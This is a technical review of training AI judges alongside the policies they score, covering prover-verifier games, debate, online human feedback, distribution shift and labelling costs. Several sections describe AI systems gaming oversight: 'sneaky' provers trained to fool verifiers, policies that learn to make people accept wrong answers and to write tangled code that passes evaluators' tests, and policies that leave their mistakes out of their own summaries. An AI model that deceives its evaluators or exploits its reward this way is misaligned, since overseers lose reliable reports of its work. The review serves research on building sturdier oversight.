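A judge trained on planted errors may learn to recognise the helper model's style instead of the mistakes. In *Cooper*, the helper is a copy of the original policy, which should reduce the difference in style. A developer could also have the helper rewrite some correct answers without changing their results, so that its style no longer indicates an error. The developer can test the judge on mistakes that the policy made by itself to find out whether the judge has learned more than the style.

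### Helpful and deceptive provers

A fixed set of planted errors soon becomes too easy for a judge. A prover-verifier game trains a model, the prover, to produce errors that are harder to detect. The prover writes solutions, and the judge, called the verifier, predicts whether they are correct.

Anil and colleagues proposed the idea in 2021 and tested it on simple yes-or-no tasks, where the prover tried to convince the verifier that the answer was yes. They showed that the game's rules affect whether it settles on useful proofs. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied the idea to language models and school mathematics in 2024. They wanted a verifier that accepts a helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution that a deceptive, or "sneaky", prover of the same kind could write.

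They gave half of the training questions to the prover and half to the verifier. Each round had two phases.

1. The verifier started from its original parameters and trained on solutions to its own questions. The solutions came from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones, and the algebra program SymPy supplied the labels.
2. The prover also started from its original parameters and trained against the new verifier, which stayed fixed. One model learned both roles, with a prompt telling it whether to be helpful or sneaky. Training stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones.

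The prover's reward combined the verifier's score with the true label. Let V′ be the score of a solution minus the average score of the solutions to the same question in the same role. A solution fits its role if it is right and the role is helpful, or wrong and the role is sneaky. The reward was

- V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits its role,
- −V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not,
- −1 if V′ ≤ 0.

A solution therefore had to be more convincing than average to earn any reward. An alternative reward gave every solution that fit the prover's role its raw score and every other solution a fixed penalty. It worked less well, and between rounds 1 and 3 the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier, when it should have needed more. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning anything about correctness,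 the same danger as with planted errors.

With the first reward, the verifier became harder to fool. To test it, the researchers trained separate sneaky provers that shared no parameters with the helpful one. A verifier pretrained with one hundredth of the prover's computation withstood every attack after round 0, for up to 8,000 training steps. With one thousandth, attacks succeeded until round 4. Using one ten-thousandth made training unstable. A verifier pretrained with as much computation as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues note that poor training settings could also explain the failures at both extremes. They tried only a few kinds of attack, so a different one might work.

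People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became more accurate on the helpful prover's work as the rounds went on. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's work, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The drop suggests that errors that still fooled a well-trained small verifier were often hard for people to spot too.

The game made the helpful prover less accurate than a model trained only to be right, at about 60% compared with 80% in Kim and Lee (2026), *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by splitting the prover's work between two models. A solver trains only on correctness and then stays fixed, and a translator rewrites its solutions to make them easier to check. This faithful translator earns reward for keeping the solver's answer and, when that answer is right, for convincing the verifier. A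 sneaky translator receives the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier trains on ground-truth labels for both translators' solutions, with more weight on recent rounds.

In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver answered 57.0% of test questions correctly, and the faithful translator's versions were correct on 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary game was correct on 22.3%. That gap may be inflated because, as they note, the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, as one would hope. The translations also looked shorter and better structured, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check.

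None of these verifiers has a guarantee that holds against every possible prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts them with the verifier in *Self-Proving Models* (2025), which is a fixed procedure written by hand. That verifier's guarantee against false proofs has to hold for any prover, but someone must first be able to write down the checks.

### Updating the judge and the policy in the same run

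In *RL Tango*, the judge learns while the policy trains, with one judge update after every three policy updates. The policy is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the judge is Qwen2.5-7B, which starts out weaker at mathematics. The judge writes an assessment of each step in a solution and gives a final verdict. It gets a reward of 1 if the verdict agrees with the answer key, plus a bonus for following the required format. Nobody labels the individual steps. The judge trains alone for 40 training steps before it starts to influence the policy.

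The policy, however, learns mainly from the answer key. The judge's assessments of individual steps start with a weight of 0.1 under GRPO, and the weight shrinks to 0.001, partly to limit reward hacking. The judge's final verdict is not part of the policy's reward.

After 200 training steps, the policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 37.0% for a policy trained on the answer key alone. Two other training algorithms produced similar gains. The average weights the five tests equally, though some are very small. On AIME 2025, for example, a rise from 10% to 20% means six correct answers instead of three. On the two larger tests, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, the gain was about 7 points.

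The researchers also tested whether both models need to learn, using 1.5-billion-parameter models on the simple task of joining the last letters of a list of words. When they froze the policy, the judge improved and then levelled off. When they froze the judge, the policy made no progress for the first 20 steps and finished below a policy trained without any judge. Both models did best when they trained together. This supports updating the judge, but the answer key always supplied most of the reward in this test, so a bad judge could only slow the policy down.

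In *Cooper*, by contrast, the policy's reward comes entirely from the judge, which is updated at every training step. The frozen judge's failure, described earlier, began around step 120. When Hong and colleagues rounded the updated judge's scores to 0 or 1, like Math-Verify's, the judge's small advantage over Math-Verify alone fell from 0.54 to 0.38 points.

The judge's own accuracy on a fixed test stayed at about 89.7% throughout, changing by less than half a point. The updates kept the judge from getting worse on that test but did not make it better. The test cannot measure whether the judge improved on the policy's latest answers. More importantly, a judge that sees the reference answer only has to recognise whether two answers match, so the experiment provides little evidence about judging without a reference.

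*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports a training run in which a version of Claude 2 argued for each of two possible answers to a question, and a judge chose between them without a reference answer. The questions were about long passages that only the debating model could read. A program marked which quotations came from the passage. The winning argument received a reward equal to the judge's margin of preference, and the losing argument received a penalty of the same size. At the same time, the judge trained on the correct answers to these questions, with the arguments as input.

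On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. Each version of the judge faced the same range of debaters, so easier debates cannot explain the gain. The debaters also became more convincing to the judge, but stronger debaters did not make it noticeably more accurate. The trained judge still did much worse when the debater arguing for the wrong answer was the stronger one, though the drop was smaller than for the original judge. The debates were also limited in that neither side saw the other's argument.

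### Training the judge first

A developer can also finish training the judge before starting to train the policy. In *VeriCUA*, the judge decides whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. It lists conditions to check, such as whether every slide has notes, and can use a separate model, the probe, to look for missing evidence. The judge gives a verdict after at most two inspections. The probe stays fixed, so any improvement comes from the judge making better choices about what to inspect and when to stop.

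The judge first imitates examples from a larger model whose verdicts were correct. It then trains by reinforcement learning, with its verdicts scored against a script that tests whether the agent succeeded. Skipping an inspection raises both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one, and failing to reach a verdict scores lowest. Because an inspection can alter the computer's state, the judge gets only one attempt per case. The algorithm therefore compares the reward for that attempt with those from other cases in the batch.

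Training raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the script from 69.58% to 74.08%, averaged over three environments. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, reached 68.72% even with examples in its prompt. On desktop tasks, the only kind the judge had trained on, agreement rose from 73.73% to 79.41% through imitation and to 82.00% through reinforcement learning. Access to evidence mattered about as much as training, since the trained judge's agreement on desktop cases was only 74.09% without inspections.

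The other two environments were new to the judge. Its agreement rose by 4.00 points on mobile tasks and by 1.25 points on web tasks. Each test had 100 cases with four judgements per case, so the web gain is five judgements out of 400 and could be due to chance. Smaller judges started lower and gained more. On web tasks, the 2-billion-parameter version improved by 7.00 points and the 1-billion-parameter version by 21.75. The skill therefore carried over to new software, at least for weak judges, although a script could still check the outcome of every task.

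The researchers then froze the judge and used it to train an agent. The agent solved 132 of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with 123 before training and 128 when it trained on an untrained judge's verdicts. It solved 17 of the 74 tasks that involved several applications, which it had not trained on, compared with 13 before training and 15 with the untrained judge. The trained judge was also more accurate than the untrained one during the agent's training (81.4% against 77.8%). Its advantage in tasks solved is small, and the researchers did not compare a frozen judge with one that keeps learning in this experiment.

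*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains weak judges on debates between stronger models. Two copies of Qwen-14B argue for opposite answers over three turns. The judge, the smaller Qwen-7B, then trains on the question, the transcript and the true label. Four such judges, each with a different set of debates, label new questions. A Qwen-14B student then trains on the average of their predictions.

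On science questions, the student reached 92.6% accuracy, compared with 91.5% when its labels came from a judge trained without debates. Most of the gain came from combining judges trained on different debates. A single debate-trained judge produced a student with 91.7%, and four judges trained on the same debates produced one with 91.8%. Two other question sets showed gains of 0.6 and 0.7 points. On the fourth, which used human preferences as labels, all results were between 48.8% and 50.8%, about the same as guessing. Longer debates lowered accuracy, apparently because the debaters lost track of the transcript. These figures measure the student's accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about the judges. The debaters were never trained, so the judges did not have to adapt to changes in them.

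The table compares the designs on the features that matter for co-training.

| Design | The judge while the policy trains | Source of the policy's reward | Does the judge see the true answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Fixed within a round, retrained from its original parameters between rounds | The judge's score and the true label | No |
| Kim and Lee | Fixed within a round, retrained from its original parameters between rounds | The judge's score, agreement with the solver and the true label | No |
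| *RL Tango* | One update for every three policy updates | Mostly the true label, with a small part from the judge | No |
| *Cooper* | An update at every step | The judge's score | Yes |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Updates during the same run | The judge's preference, in some runs with a second score for general quality | No |
| *VeriCUA* | Frozen | The judge's verdict | No |
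| *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Training finishes before the student starts | The judges' labels | No |

Only the last four make the policy depend on the judge for information about correctness. Of those, only the Anthropic run updates a judge without showing it the answer. That experiment is small, with 1,586 training questions and 50 reported steps.

### Mistakes by the checker

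A judge inherits the mistakes of its label source, so one trained on Math-Verify's rejections as well as its acceptances would learn to reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found a similar fault in rules for agents that handle travel, banking and office tasks. The rules flagged 71 training runs in which the agent had completed its task but apparently broken a policy. In 26 of them, the rules had refused a legitimate action. As a low-effort check before training, the study recommends running the starting model's outputs through the checker and looking for refusals of actions that the task requires.

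During training, a developer can read a sample of the answers where the judge and the checker disagree. This works best early, because once the judge has learned the checker's mistakes, the two no longer disagree about them. For the same reason, some audit labels should come from a different checker or a careful person.

Some policies can tolerate a fair number of mistakes in their rewards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues, as its subtitle puts it, that post-training is "robust to erroneous rewards". But it measures cheap verifiers against a better model, which may also be wrong. It also does not examine which kinds of error cause harm, although Egashira and colleagues showed with their faulty checkers that the kind of error can matter more than the number of errors.

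### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

An answer key gives the same label to a sound solution and a lucky guess. The share of correct answers that are lucky guesses depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a policy reasons soundly on 60% of questions and guesses on the rest. If there are two possible answers, it gets another 20% right by guessing, so a quarter of its correct answers are lucky guesses. If a guess succeeds only once in a hundred times, the share is below 1%. Training a judge on yes-or-no questions therefore teaches it to accept much more bad reasoning than training it on questions with numerical answers.

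The judge in *RL Tango* learned something about individual steps from labels on final answers. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, it scored 43.9, compared with 32.6 for an ordinary model of the same size. The score combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, and 100 is perfect, so the judge still made many mistakes. Its accuracy on steps also rose in the last-letter task, but there one wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong, so the final label reveals almost everything about the steps, more than it would in most reasoning.

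Rewarding a policy only for right answers can also make its reasoning harder to judge. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover on correctness alone, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People checking them became slower and less accurate.

A developer can test whether a judge checks the reasoning by giving it solutions with a planted error in the middle and the right answer at the end. A judge that accepts them has learned to look mainly at the answer. That may be harmless if the judge only has to grade final answers, but not if it has to give the policy feedback on which steps were sound.

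### Memorised questions

A judge that trains repeatedly on the same questions can memorise the answers and stop using the arguments. Its verdicts during training then look accurate, but the debaters learn little from them because a better argument no longer changes the reward. The warning sign is that the judge's accuracy keeps improving on its training questions but not on new ones.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* includes a control, a "blind" judge that trained on the same questions and correct answers but never saw the arguments. On the 500 new questions, its accuracy was 67.2% at the start, 66.0% after 25 steps and 67.0% after 50, so whatever it had memorised did not help. The ordinary judge's improvement on those questions must therefore have come from making better use of the arguments.

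Training the judge and the policy on separate questions, as in the prover-verifier games, keeps answers the judge has memorised from affecting the policy's rewards. A large supply of questions also helps. *RL Tango* had 455,000 questions, and 200 policy updates in batches of 256 could use at most about 51,000 of them, so the judge had little opportunity to see a question twice. Neither precaution helps if the judge saw the questions during pretraining. The safest questions for an audit are ones people wrote after the judge's pretraining data ended.

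### Labels that cover only the easy cases

A set of questions with known answers excludes any that nobody could answer, and checkers often leave out the awkward cases among the rest. To build their original judge, Hong and colleagues collected 65,000 answers and kept the 58,700 on which Math-Verify and a language model agreed. This made the labels more reliable but removed the answers that were hardest to classify. The tests in *VeriCUA* include only cases whose outcome stayed the same when the researchers repeated the agent's actions six times, so the reported agreement does not measure how the judge handles unstable outcomes.

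Training against the judge can make a rare weakness common, as in the 1,000-answer example. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of the kinds of answers that received labels and on 50% of other kinds. If the unlabeled kinds make up a tenth of the policy's output, the judge is right 86% of the time. If the policy learns that wrong answers of these kinds are more likely to be accepted, and these kinds grow to half of its output, the judge's accuracy falls to 70%.

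An audit should report accuracy separately by difficulty and by type of answer, because an overall average can hide the problem. On ProcessBench, the *RL Tango* judge scored 53.1 on school mathematics and 36.3 on the hardest set of competition problems. The developer should also count the answers that the checker could not label, since the judge has to score those too.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a way to choose which cases to label during training. In each round, small classifiers sort the questions into three groups. The method obtains the true answer for one group, uses the policy's provisional answer for another and leaves out the rest. The classifiers also train on the new true answers, with a balance of right and wrong cases, so they learn as the policy changes. But if the hardest questions are repeatedly left out, neither the policy nor the classifiers will learn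 from them.

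## Asking people to label the policy's current outputs

Many questions have no answer key, but a person can still judge the answers. If a developer collects human judgments of the policy's current outputs, the AI judge can learn about a new kind of answer soon after it appears. Researchers call this online, or iterated, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### One round of labelling

The standard loop that *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes is as follows, with the choice of answers shown as a separate step.

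1. The latest policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The developer chooses which answers people will see.
3. People pick the better of two answers, or accept or reject a single one.
4. The training algorithm updates the judge on the new labels, mixed with older ones.
5. The policy resumes training on the new judge's scores.

For comparisons, step 4 usually uses the same kind of loss as *Cooper*, −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)). The difference between two scores then gives the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. A judge trained this way learns which of two wrong answers people like better, but not that both are wrong. A developer who needs the judge to assess correctness should ask labelers whether each answer is correct.

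Step 2 matters because some labels are of little use for training the judge. For example, a comparison between two nearly identical answers gives almost no information about what people want. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* criticises the usual practice of relying on the policy's own randomness for variety, which wastes labels. One alternative is to train several judges and label the pairs on which they disagree. Another is to adapt a rule from *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving conversational models in production. The developers trained the policy on prompts where the judge's scores were low or varied widely between answers, and the same rule could also select answers for labelling.

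### From Pong to weekly updates

The case for collecting labels during training goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues. They trained a judge on comparisons of an agent's behaviour and used its scores to train the agent. In one test, when they collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The judge had learned only part of the goal from the early comparisons, and the agent soon behaved in ways they didn't cover.

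In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues applied the idea to a language model with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The judge's scores predicted these choices well for ordinary replies but less reliably at high scores. Bai and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of very good replies in the data.

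Their remedy was to train the best policy they could, let crowdworkers talk to it, add the new comparisons to the old ones, and train a new judge and policy on the combined data. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons, on top of 96,000 earlier ones about helpfulness. Since reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies less varied, they let crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once.

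The new comparisons were harder to predict because better replies are harder to tell apart. The final judge matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of pairs from the original model and 67% of pairs from the policies trained during those weeks.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy to one trained only on the earlier data. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the newer policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings, including a judge that could read twice as much of the conversation. To control for these differences, they trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the original model. The other drew a third of its data from the original model, a third from replies that an earlier judge had picked out of several candidates, and a third from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained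 on the mixed data.

This control rules out the amount of data and the settings as explanations for the gain, but some of the gain could still come from the picked replies rather than the weekly rounds. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think the quality of their work probably improved, so later labels may have been better for reasons unrelated to the policy.

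The experiment also measured preference, not accuracy. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work.

### More frequent updates

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on human feedback in production as an ongoing process. *CharacterFlywheel* recommends short cycles and prompts similar to those the current policy receives.

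*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) shortens the cycle much further. For each of 64 prompts, the policy writes 16 answers, and the labeller compares two of them chosen at random. The judge trains on these 64 comparisons before the next policy update. Using a judge worked better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. With earlier online methods, the policy improved for a number of batches and then got sharply worse. The researchers avoided this with an adjustment they call an "affirmative nudge".

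The labeller was a program that simulates human feedback, so it provided labels without delay or fatigue. At three minutes per comparison, 20 people would need about ten minutes to label 64 comparisons, and training would have to pause for them before every policy update. The experiment is good evidence that frequent labels help, but it does not test whether people could supply them at that pace.

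### Why old labels stop fitting

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the effect of distribution shift mathematically. Let θ be the judge's parameters, and let L(θ; π) be its average comparison loss on pairs of answers written by policy π. Call the policy that wrote the labelled answers π₁ and the current policy πᵢ. Training on the old labels finds the parameters θ_old that minimise L(θ; π₁). But the judge now scores answers by πᵢ, so the developer wants the parameters θ_new that minimise L(θ; πᵢ). By definition,

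L(θ_old; πᵢ) ≥ L(θ_new; πᵢ).

The two sides are usually equal only at the first training step, when πᵢ is still π₁. After that, even unlimited labels on old answers would not make the two sides equal, because they would only make the estimate of θ_old more precise.

The argument assumes that the judge can only approximate human preferences. The best approximation then depends on which answers are common. Suppose people like longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that. An unusually crude judge can learn only one rule, either "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The developer has 100 labelled pairs from the old policy.

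| Length of both answers | Pairs in the old data | Share of pairs now | Answer people prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 300 words | 90 | 20% | The longer one |
| Over 300 words | 10 | 80% | The shorter one |

On the old data, "longer is better" is right 90% of the time, so the judge learns it. The policy then writes longer and longer answers until most pairs are over 300 words, where the rule is wrong. The judge's accuracy falls to 20%, although nobody's preferences have changed.

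### Reweighting the old labels

New labels would correct this judge, but so might a different use of the old ones. Importance weighting counts each old pair more heavily if the current policy is more likely to write it. For a pair of answers a and b, the weight is

w = [πᵢ(a) × πᵢ(b)] / [π₁(a) × π₁(b)],

where π(a) is the probability that the policy writes answer a. Averaged over the old pairs, the weighted loss estimates the loss on current pairs.

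In the example, each pair of long answers gets a weight of 80/10 = 8, and each pair of short answers gets 20/90, or about 0.22. The ten long pairs then have a total weight of 80, and the 90 short pairs have a total weight of 20. Without any new labels, the judge switches to "shorter is better", which is right on 80% of current pairs.

However, the new rule depends on only ten labels. A standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 16, so the 100 weighted labels are about as informative as 16 ordinary ones. If the old data had contained no long pairs, reweighting could not have revealed that people dislike padding.

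With real language models, the weights become extreme. If the new policy makes every token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to avoid relying on a handful of pairs. This turns 21,000 into 1.01, so the old labels counted almost equally in training the judge. They retrained the judge after every 100,000 answers the policy wrote in training. They also changed the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference version, using the most recent policy as the reference instead of the original.

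In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter judge stood in for people, both to label the training pairs and to decide whether the policy's outputs beat reference answers. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy won 73.6% of comparisons after three rounds of this training, compared with 62.9% for standard training, averaged over three runs. With another small model, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% on summaries and from 66.1% to 69.5% on chatbot questions, each in a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied and judged the comparisons instead, the rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

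Much of the gain may not come from reweighting. In a separate single-run test, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Changing only the reference version, while keeping the original judge, reached 67.5%, which is about two-thirds of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues did not test a judge retrained on fresh labels, so the experiments don't show how many fresh labels reweighting could replace. Reweighting is an inexpensive addition for a developer who already has labels, but it cannot provide information about answers that nobody has labelled.

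### What fresh labels cost

Each weekly round at Anthropic produced about 4,400 comparisons. The cost of repeating this depends mainly on how long each label takes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, allowed people three minutes for a reading question and ten for a short program. For reading questions, they paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

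The table assumes five rounds of 4,400 labels, one person per label, pay of $40 an hour and 20 people working 40 hours a week. For agents, it assumes that a token is three-quarters of a word and that people read every word once, at 240 words a minute.

| What people judge | Minutes per label | Hours per round | Time for 20 people to finish a round | Pay for five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short answer | 3 | 220 | 1.4 working days | $44,000 |
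| A short program | 10 | 733 | 4.6 working days | $147,000 |
| An agent's transcript of 100,000 tokens | 313 | 22,900 | 29 weeks | $4.6 million |
| An agent's transcript of 1 million tokens | 3,125 | 229,000 | 5.5 years | $46 million |

For long transcripts, time is a bigger obstacle than money. Twenty people would need more than half a year to read 4,400 transcripts of 100,000 tokens each. Either the policy's training pauses until they finish, or the policy changes so much that the labels are no longer fresh. In one week they could read about 154 transcripts of that length, or 15 transcripts of a million tokens each. That might be enough to notice a new kind of failure, but it is very little for training a judge.

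These figures are probably too low for agents, since checking work takes longer than reading it, and a second opinion doubles the cost. People could save time by reading only parts of a transcript, but someone or something has to choose those parts. If the policy influences that choice, for instance by writing its own summary, it can learn to leave out its mistakes.

### A judge trained on human verdicts

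*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used human labels collected for two earlier studies. The questions were about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not, so the judge had to rely on the debaters' arguments and quotations. The researchers also used "consultancy", in which a model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The assigned answer was right half the time.

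Ordinary GPT-4 Turbo was a poor judge for this purpose. Its stated probabilities were overconfident, and it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. The researchers trained it on human verdicts on 851 debates and 760 consultancies, along with each person's confidence. They estimate that about 10% of the verdicts could be wrong. After training, the judge was more accurate and better calibrated on both debates and consultancies.

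They then froze the judge and trained 8-billion-parameter models to persuade it. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during debate training. Across all stages of training, it was right in 77% of debates and 68% of consultancies. It was right 75% of the time when it read independent arguments for both answers side by side, so most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from seeing both cases rather than from the rebuttals.

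A judge trained on human labels can be more accurate than the people who labelled its data if their mistakes are random, because random mistakes lower its confidence without changing its verdicts. It has no such advantage when their mistakes are systematic. It also can't use a passage of the story that nobody quoted.

These human labels were not fresh. The judge never trained on transcripts by the debaters in the experiment, and its verdicts show signs of distribution shift. It sided with the consultant only 36% of the time at the start of consultancy training and 50% at the end. The researchers suspect that the first consultant's arguments were weaker than those in the labelled data, or just different.

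They also tested whether persuasive arguments worked on an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that some consultants had learned tricks specific to the judge they trained against. A developer can use the same test to decide when a judge needs new labels. If the policy's success with its own judge keeps rising but its success with a second judge does not, the policy has probably found a weakness in its own judge.

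### When people have the same blind spot

Fresh labels can correct mistakes that the judge makes but the labellers don't. If the labellers share a mistake, new labels reinforce it, and the judge rewards the policy for exploiting it.

Wen and colleagues tried to measure the extent of this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading questions, they used two judges, one trained on human verdicts about similar arguments and one trained on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they designed the reward to imitate how people check code. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

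They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge outputs from before and after training. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version had written each output. The false-positive rates below come from questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate after training |
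|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judge trained on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, judge trained on chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The proportion of correct answers barely changed. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

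This study kept its rewards fixed, so it does not directly test online labelling. But the human verdicts after training are the labels a developer would have received by asking for fresh ones. On reading questions, people went from rejecting most of these wrong answers to accepting most of them, and a judge retrained on their verdicts would have learned to accept them too.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, up by 48%. On a marketplace test set, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths.

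### A dispute about the evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the reading experiment. They found that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The judge did not see the story. The policy could rarely find the right answer and the judge could not recognise it, so the policy could learn little except how to persuade.

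They reran the training against the judge based on chatbot preferences, using a newer model and giving both the policy and the judge the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the judge's reward rose with it. When they went back to the cut version of the story but kept the newer model, the policy learned little beyond guessing. But its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result may depend on the older model or other details as well as the cuts.

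*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They point out that popular training software often shortens inputs. They withheld the story from the judge on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either.

The reply is reasonable for the judge, since developers want help with the tasks that people can't fully check. It is less convincing for the policy, because a developer would normally let a model read the text it has to answer questions about. The corrected run shows that training on an imperfect judge can improve accuracy when both models are able to find the correct answer. The danger is greater when a task is too hard for the policy, because a persuasive wrong answer is then often the best it can produce.

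The critique does not overturn several of the findings. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the run with the judge trained on similar arguments. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute how strongly ordinary training produces this behaviour.

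### Helping people judge better

A blind spot in a three-minute check may disappear when people have more time or better information. The official answers to the reading questions come from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, which assumes that careful readers can settle the questions. The human verdicts that Arnesen and colleagues used were right about 90% of the time on questions from the same collection. The people who gave those verdicts could not read the stories, but they had arguments and quotations from debaters or consultants. Wen's evaluators had the story but only three minutes, and they were wrong about 40% of the time even before the policy trained. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the people and arguments were different, and no policy had trained against the more accurate group's verdicts.

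Direct tests of whether debate helps people have had mixed results. Arnesen and colleagues describe two studies by Parrish and colleagues in which short debates did not make people more accurate on these reading questions. Michael and colleagues later found that people did better with debate than with a single consultant. They attribute this to holding longer debates and letting judges ask questions. Their judges also couldn't read the story, so the debaters had more to contribute. Khan and colleagues found that people were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled.

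People can also read a model's critique of an answer before judging it. Wen and colleagues list critiques, debate and automatically written tests as promising aids, but note that most studies of these aids do not test them on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that catches ordinary mistakes may miss the ones a policy has learned to hide. A critic trained against the same labellers may also learn to persuade them instead of informing them, as critics did with their judges in the earlier debate experiments. If a model writes the labels after reading a critique, they depend on that model's reliability as well as the critic's.

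Expert review without a time limit is the most dependable of these options, but it takes the most work. If five experts each spend half an hour on an output, one label takes 150 minutes of work. The 220 hours needed for 4,400 quick labels would produce only 88 expert labels. Adding those 88 to the quick labels would hardly change the judge. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, where labellers accept 90% of the persuasive false ones, making 2% of the labels correct would lower the judge's score for those false answers only from 0.90 to 0.88.

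Expert labels are more useful for checking the other labellers. In each round, experts can review a random sample of outputs that already have quick labels, and the developer can then calculate what share of the wrong outputs the quick labellers accepted. If 44 of the 88 outputs are wrong, this estimate is typically off by about 7 percentage points. That is usually precise enough to reveal a rise as large as the one from 41% to 65% in Wen's reading experiment. Such a rise means that the policy is learning to get people to accept wrong outputs, and that collecting more quick labels will make the judge worse.

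## Training the judge on its own verdicts and on debate wins

A judge's own verdicts cost far less than human labels, so developers have tried several ways of training on them. The argument from the truth-anchor test implies that this training gives the judge no new information about correctness, but researchers have reported large gains in some experiments. Most of these gains came from information already in the model or from outside labels used elsewhere in the procedure.

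| Variant | What changes during training | Target | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | One model that answers and judges | The answer it scored highest, over the one it scored lowest | Human examples and rankings at the start; pretraining |
| Meta-rewarding | The same, with direct training in judging | In addition, the judgement it ranked best, over the one it ranked worst | Human rankings at the start; pretraining |
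| Majority vote | The policy, whose samples also supply the label | The most common answer among its samples | Pretraining |
| Debate wins | The judge, and usually the debaters | The side the judge chose | The debaters' arguments, but no label |

### A model that scores its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 as both policy and judge. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. An early version of the model wrote the judging examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings of the same answers. Each later round had four steps.

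1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model scores every answer out of 5, three times, and the average becomes the reward.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, unless the scores are equal.
4. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one.

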